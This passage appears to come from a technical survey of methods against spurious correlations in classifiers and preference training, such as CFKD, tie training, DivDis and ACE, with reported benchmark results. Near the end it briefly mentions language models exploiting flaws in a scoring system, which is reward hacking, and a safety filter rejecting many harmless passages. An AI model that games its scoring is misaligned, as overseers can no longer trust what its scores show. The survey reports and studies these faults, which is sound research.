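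Last-layer retraining, proposed by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson in 2022, freezes a trained network's earlier layers and retrains only the last one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work because a network that relies on snow may still compute the animal's shape in its hidden layers but give it too little weight in the last layer. In the two-weight wolf classifier, retraining gives the background no weight, because the familiar and unfamiliar photographs cancel each other's effect on it. The method takes little compute, but it cannot recover a core feature that the earlier layers never learned.

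*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on five datasets. Each of the first four had 1,000 training images and a strong spurious correlation. The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups, so a classifier that used only the spurious feature would score about 50%.

| Target concept | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
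|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Cancer in a tissue image | Hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 |

Both methods helped greatly with the tissue images and very little with the copyright tag. Neither can do much when the few counterexamples represent their groups poorly, since giving an image more weight does not add variety.

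Some methods train without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, treats its errors as likely counterexamples, and trains again with more weight on them. But engineers usually choose its settings by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7 per cent with settings chosen this way, and 62.5 per cent with settings chosen by average accuracy. Much of the method's benefit therefore came from the group labels in the validation set.

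### Editing text by hand

People can write counterexamples if the data have too few. In 2020 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to edit film reviews to reverse the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set, but classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

The benefit does not always extend to other text. William Huang and colleagues reported the same year that adding edited examples to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, did not improve generalisation compared with using unedited data. In 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He suggested that this may happen because editors change only some of the words that bear on the label. An editor who changes "a gripping film" to "a dull film" may leave other words that bear on the film's quality unchanged. Those words then appear equally often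 with both labels, so the classifier can learn to ignore them. If editors always make the same kind of change, the classifier can stop using one spurious rule but learn another that is too narrow.

### Generated images and a teacher

Changing a photograph by hand is harder than changing a sentence, so Bender and colleagues use an image generator. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), starts with a trained classifier and a photograph it labels correctly, such as one of a blond woman. The generator alters the photograph as little as possible until the classifier's output changes to "not blond". A teacher, who may be a person, then judges whether the hair is still blond.

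If the generator darkened the hair, the classifier was using the right feature. If it turned the woman into a blond man, the classifier was relying on sex. The teacher then labels the new image "blond", which makes it a counterexample from a group with few real photographs. Engineers add such images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat. The teacher has to recognise blond hair but does not need to suspect that sex is the spurious feature.

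Held-out images have the same gap as the training data. Bender and colleagues therefore decide when to stop by measuring the proportion of altered validation images in which, according to the teacher, the generator changed the core feature.

CFKD scored 94.5 on the square, 79.6 on smiling, 79.1 on blond hair, 78.7 on the tissue images and 83.9 on the follicles. It beat every other method except on the tissue images, where a method that discourages a network from using an identified feature scored 81.3. CFKD also worked on the square and on smiling when the correlation was complete.

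In most of these experiments, however, the teacher was another classifier, trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. Those data contained the counterexamples that the first classifier lacked. The scores therefore show that CFKD can transfer knowledge from a teacher trained on counterexamples, which is a weaker result than success in a project without such data. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the square, with a weaker correlation. The person's labels improved the classifier, but less than the other classifier's labels did.

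A poor teacher or generator can make the method fail. When the teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. With three older generators, accuracy on the tissue images either stayed at 55.3% or fell, to as low as 48.4%. The generator must also be able to draw the combination missing from the training data, which is presumably easier for a square on a dark background than for diseased tissue.

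*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) applies CFKD to datasets with few positive examples. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is irrelevant to the label and appears in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n positive examples is 2^(1−n). For ten positives this is 1 in 512, so among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would have the same value in all ten by chance. Negative examples can rule out many of these features, but not one that rarely appears in negatives, such as a copyright tag.

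In an experiment on recognising smiles, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples, CFKD raised the F1 score from 77.6 to 89.6. On tissue images, with 200 positives and 6,000 negatives, CFKD left the score unchanged at 91.5. The teachers were again classifiers trained on better data.

### Ties in preference learning

A similar problem arises in preference training, which teaches a language model from comparisons between replies. If better replies are usually longer, length can serve as a spurious feature. In a 2026 paper, Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and colleagues proved that a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can leave weight on such a feature even with unlimited data from the same source. The proof assumes that preferences depend only on core features, that the model scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that training changes the weights only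 slightly.

For each pair of replies, let the margin m be the amount by which training has raised the better reply's score relative to the worse one's. DPO minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)). For small margins this is close to

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8,

and the weights that minimise this approximation are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Here μ lists the average difference between the better and worse reply in each feature, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences.

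Suppose one reply in each pair is better, by 1 point in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. The better reply is also longer in 90 per cent of pairs, regardless of how much better it is. If length counts as +1 when the better reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the formula gives weights of 0.30 for quality and 0.33 for length. With quality alone, some margins would be three times as large as others. Adding length makes the margins more even, which lowers the approximate loss, so length gets weight although it never determines which reply is better. Adding more pairs of the same kind leaves μ and Σ unchanged, so the weights stay the same.

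The remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good replies and randomly labels one reply in each pair as better. The two replies differ only in spurious features, so the model can reduce its loss on these pairs only by giving those features less weight. The next table shows the same calculation with ties in which one reply is longer.

| Share of ties in the training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
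|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The theorem assumes small changes, and the margins in this example are too large for the approximation to be accurate, so the example only illustrates the mechanism. Quality also predicts every preference perfectly here, so a linear model trained for long enough would shift its weight to quality, as the two-weight wolf classifier does once both cells are filled. The theorem describes training that ends well before that point.

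Experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Moya, Thornley and colleagues trained a small neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent regardless of the number of pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 32,000 pairs.

They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to recommend hotels, using artificial data in which irrelevant details such as the street number almost perfectly matched the hotel's true value. After ordinary training, the model was right 64 per cent of the time when those correlations were reversed. Adding 30 per cent ties raised this to 87 per cent if the tied hotels differed greatly in the irrelevant details and to 77 per cent if they differed little. Accuracy on ordinary test questions hardly changed.

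*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) recommends training on the ties with the largest margins in either direction, where the margin m is the difference between the model's scores for the two replies. A tie's effect on the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie whose replies the model already scores equally has no effect. Under a simplified statistical model of the differences between replies, choosing the largest margins is best on average when only the margins are known, although an individual tie can still increase reliance on a spurious feature. In the paper's experiments, selected ties reduced this reliance by a similar amount to randomly chosen ones, with fewer examples.

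Tie training can work without anyone identifying the spurious feature, as long as some tied replies differ in it, but someone has to recognise that the replies are equally good. A judge who is impressed by length might rate a long, mediocre reply equal to a short, good one, and training on such ties would teach the model the judge's bias.

### Classifiers that disagree on unlabelled inputs

Sometimes unlabelled data contain counterexamples that the labelled data lack. Suppose the collector's only labelled photographs are still the original ones of wolves and huskies, but the collector also has unlabelled pictures from where the classifier will be used. Some of these show huskies on snow or wolves on grass, but nobody has marked which ones.

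DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use such pictures to train several classifiers that agree on the labelled photographs and disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. Ideally one learns shape and another learns snow, and a few labels then show which to keep. In effect, they pick out contrasting members of the version space. With two classifiers, all three methods minimise

error of classifier 1 + error of classifier 2 + λ × penalty,

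where both errors come from the labelled photographs, the penalty comes from the unlabelled ones, and λ sets its importance. The methods differ in the penalty. In what follows, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "wolf" that the two classifiers give to an unlabelled photograph.

#### DivDis

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to make the two classifiers' outputs statistically independent. Its penalty is their mutual information,

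Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P₁(a)P₂(b))],

where the sum covers the four possible pairs of outputs. P(a, b) is how often the classifiers give outputs a and b to the same unlabelled photograph, and P₁(a) and P₂(b) are how often each gives its output overall. The penalty is zero if one classifier's output gives no clue to the other's. An optional extra penalty stops a classifier from giving almost every unlabelled photograph the same label.

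#### D-BAT

D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewards as much disagreement as possible. Its penalty is the average over the unlabelled photographs of

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the classifiers disagree, so the penalty is zero only if they disagree on every unlabelled photograph. D-BAT trains the classifiers one at a time, penalizing each new one for agreeing with those it has already trained.

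#### ACE

ACE asks for disagreement only where it is already most likely. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, start from a minimum share of unlabelled photographs on which they expect the two concepts to disagree. For 100 photographs and a minimum of 10 per cent, the program finds the five that the classifiers are most likely to label "wolf" and "husky" respectively, and the five most likely to get the opposite pair of labels. If A and B are these two sets and each contains k photographs, the penalty is

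−(1/k) Σ_A [log p₁ + log(1 − p₂)] − (1/k) Σ_B [log(1 − p₁) + log p₂].

Training makes the classifiers more confident in these disagreements, and the program then selects the photographs again. The number selected starts at zero and grows during training. The program applies no penalty to the other unlabelled photographs, so the classifiers may agree on them.

#### How often the concepts disagree

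Each penalty includes an assumption about how often the concepts conflict in the unlabelled data, a frequency Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. The table shows the penalty for the desired pair of classifiers, one that detects shape perfectly and one that detects snow perfectly. In this example, half the animals are wolves, half the photographs show snow, and the two kinds of conflict are equally common.

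| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, minimum 10% | ACE, minimum 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |
| 50% | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method that penalises the desired pair pushes the classifiers away from it. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, for instance, D-BAT pushes the classifiers to disagree about ordinary wolves on snow. Daniels and colleagues prove that the desired pair has the lowest possible penalty under DivDis only if the two concepts are independent in the unlabelled data, and under D-BAT only if the concepts always disagree. Under ACE, each kind of conflict must be at least as common as the engineers assumed.

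A zero penalty does not guarantee success. The two classifiers could meet ACE's minimum for disagreement by differing over an unrelated feature, such as the time of day, while both classify the labelled photographs correctly.

#### Choosing a classifier with a few labels

After training, someone has to decide which classifier learned the target concept. DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the classifiers disagree on them. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the classifier that gets the most right. If one classifier uses shape and the other uses snow, one correctly labelled photograph of a husky on snow is enough to choose between them. Labelling photographs at random also works, but it wastes effort on photographs where the classifiers agree.

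Lee and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs no new labels. They compared two classifiers on Shah and colleagues' images of digits joined to vehicles, and explanation maps highlighted the digit for one classifier and the vehicle for the other. A person who knew that the vehicle mattered could therefore choose between them from a single image.

#### Results

Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from the labelled part of several standard datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DivDis also had unlabelled images that included counterexamples, and up to 16 labels for choosing between its two classifiers.

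| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, with lipstick as the spurious feature | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Contradiction between sentences, with negation as the spurious feature | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Group DRO and JTT predictably did poorly, because they cannot give extra weight to examples that do not exist. Two other comparisons are fairer. DivDis with four labelled counterexamples or other target images did better than ordinary training or last-layer retraining with 128 labelled images from the target data. Choosing between two independently trained classifiers in the same way gave a worst-group accuracy of only 36.0 per cent on Waterbirds, so DivDis needed the training for disagreement.

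The gain was smaller on a problem that arose in real medical data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, and a classifier that relies on the drain may miss untreated patients. For images without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.717 to 0.737.

Waterbirds also suits DivDis unusually well, because bird and background conflict in half of its unlabelled images, which makes them independent. Daniels and colleagues varied this rate of conflict across six datasets with complete correlations. ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent did best when the concepts conflicted in 10 per cent of unlabelled images. ACE with a minimum of 50 per cent did best when they conflicted in at least half, but did poorly when they conflicted less often. DivDis lost accuracy as the rate moved away from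 50 per cent, and D-BAT lost accuracy as it moved away from 100 per cent.

These results measure whether the classifiers learned both concepts. The researchers used the true test labels to match each classifier to a concept, so the comparison leaves out the work of choosing one. They also propose estimating the mix rate without labels by raising ACE's minimum until the penalty on held-out data rises sharply. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the cut-off knowing the true answers.

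When the labelled data contained a few counterexamples, as in the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 70.9 per cent for ACE with the higher minimum, 67.7 per cent for DivDis and 51.1 per cent for ordinary training. DivDis's score varied by about eight points between runs, so the 3.2-point gap between it and ACE is not good evidence that ACE is better.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the ACE paper's six authors, work for Aligned AI, which developed the method and partly funded the research. A footnote describes the method as "patent pending". Independent evidence on the general approach is less favourable, since Benoit and colleagues found earlier methods of this kind very sensitive to the network's design and prior training.

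Adding more candidate concepts makes the problem harder. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four classifiers, the best accuracy was 99.4 per cent for the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, but only 53.4 per cent for the hardest, a small colour photograph, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network that learned the hardest picture directly reached 68.7 per cent. If the target concept is the hardest to learn, none of the classifiers may have learned it, and the right one then can't be selected however many labels are available.

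### Asking a person about ambiguous inputs

Aligned AI's HappyFaces test, published in 2022, isolates the problem these methods try to solve. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" printed on it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD", so a classifier could learn either the expression or the word. The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". To pass, a program must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word.

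The labelled images don't show whether their designer meant the facial expression or the written word, so the test does not treat the expression as the only right answer. Once a program has a classifier for each, it can show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask for the label, which supplies the missing counterexample.

A program that has considered only one concept, like the system in the Arbital entry on tanks that asks only about brightness, will ask less useful questions. Training for disagreement addresses this by finding a second concept before asking. The neuro-symbolic label queries described earlier have an advantage because fixed rules let a program list the possible meanings.

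Asking also takes time and requires a person who can answer. A photo archive can hold back a few doubtful images for a week, but a self-driving car that encounters an ambiguous object has to act at once.

### Conservative concepts

If nobody can answer the system's questions, it can treat everything unfamiliar as negative. Yudkowsky has proposed learning conservative concepts, which are simple but include as little as possible beyond the known positive examples. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits these labels, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is even more conservative.

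For the wolf classifier, a conservative concept would require both a wolf's shape and snow. It would correctly reject a husky on snow and wrongly reject a wolf on grass. The training data still lacks the counterexamples, but the system makes only one of the two possible errors. This is an improvement when false positives are much worse than false negatives. For example, designers might restrict a planner to acts that closely resemble ones people have approved, so that a gap in the examples leads it to reject a good plan instead of accepting a terrible one.

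Learning conservative concepts of forbidden acts would make a system less cautious. A conservative concept of murder, learned from cases with adult victims, would exclude the murder of children. The system should instead learn a conservative concept of "permitted act". Redwood's injury filter followed similar reasoning, and it rejected many harmless passages as a result.

A conservative concept also shares a weakness with coverage checks based on embeddings. If the system represents shape only weakly, it will accept a husky on snow as similar to the known wolves.

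### Consistency training

Consistency training tests whether a model can correct itself without new labels from people. It trains a language model to give similar outputs when the sampling method, the format or the wording of a request changes. In the most common version, the model labels new examples itself and then trains on those labels.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested this on language models that had learned to link mentions of ambiance with positive restaurant reviews. Reliance on the spurious rule fell in 50 per cent of 173 runs, which used five ways of generating labels. This is the share expected by chance, and average changes were below four percentage points. The same methods often reduced other faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, so the training did change the models' behaviour.

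Two other methods train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. One, which compares the model's written answers, reduced reliance on the spurious rule in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 13.2 points. The other, which compares its internal activations, reduced reliance in only 6 of 20 runs, and average reliance rose by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant. Both methods also need more than unlabelled data, because someone has to identify the cue to create pairs of requests with and without it.

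The neutral result for self-generated labels makes sense because a model that consistently treats ambiance as a sign of a good review produces labels with no counterexamples to that rule. The experiment did not test training for disagreement, which uses unlabelled data to reveal alternatives to the model's current answers instead of reinforcing them. But that approach also normally needs a person to choose among the alternatives.

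### What replaces the missing counterexample

The methods add different information to the original training data.

| Method | Information added |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example, including a few counterexamples |
| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set with equal numbers from each group |
| Hand-edited text | New counterexamples, written by people who know the target concept |
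| CFKD | Altered images, with labels from a teacher who knows the target concept |
| Tie training | Judgements that two replies are equally good |
| DivDis, D-BAT and ACE | Unlabelled counterexamples, an assumption about how common they are, and a few labels or a person's choice |
| Conservative concepts | A decision about which kind of error is worse |
| Consistency training on a model's own labels | No outside judgement about the target concept |

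When the correlation is complete in the labelled data, unlabelled photographs can show that the shape rule and the snow rule differ, but not which rule is intended. Someone who knows what the classifier is for has to judge that. In its simplest test, DivDis needed only one label to choose between the rules, but only after training had produced a classifier that used the right feature.
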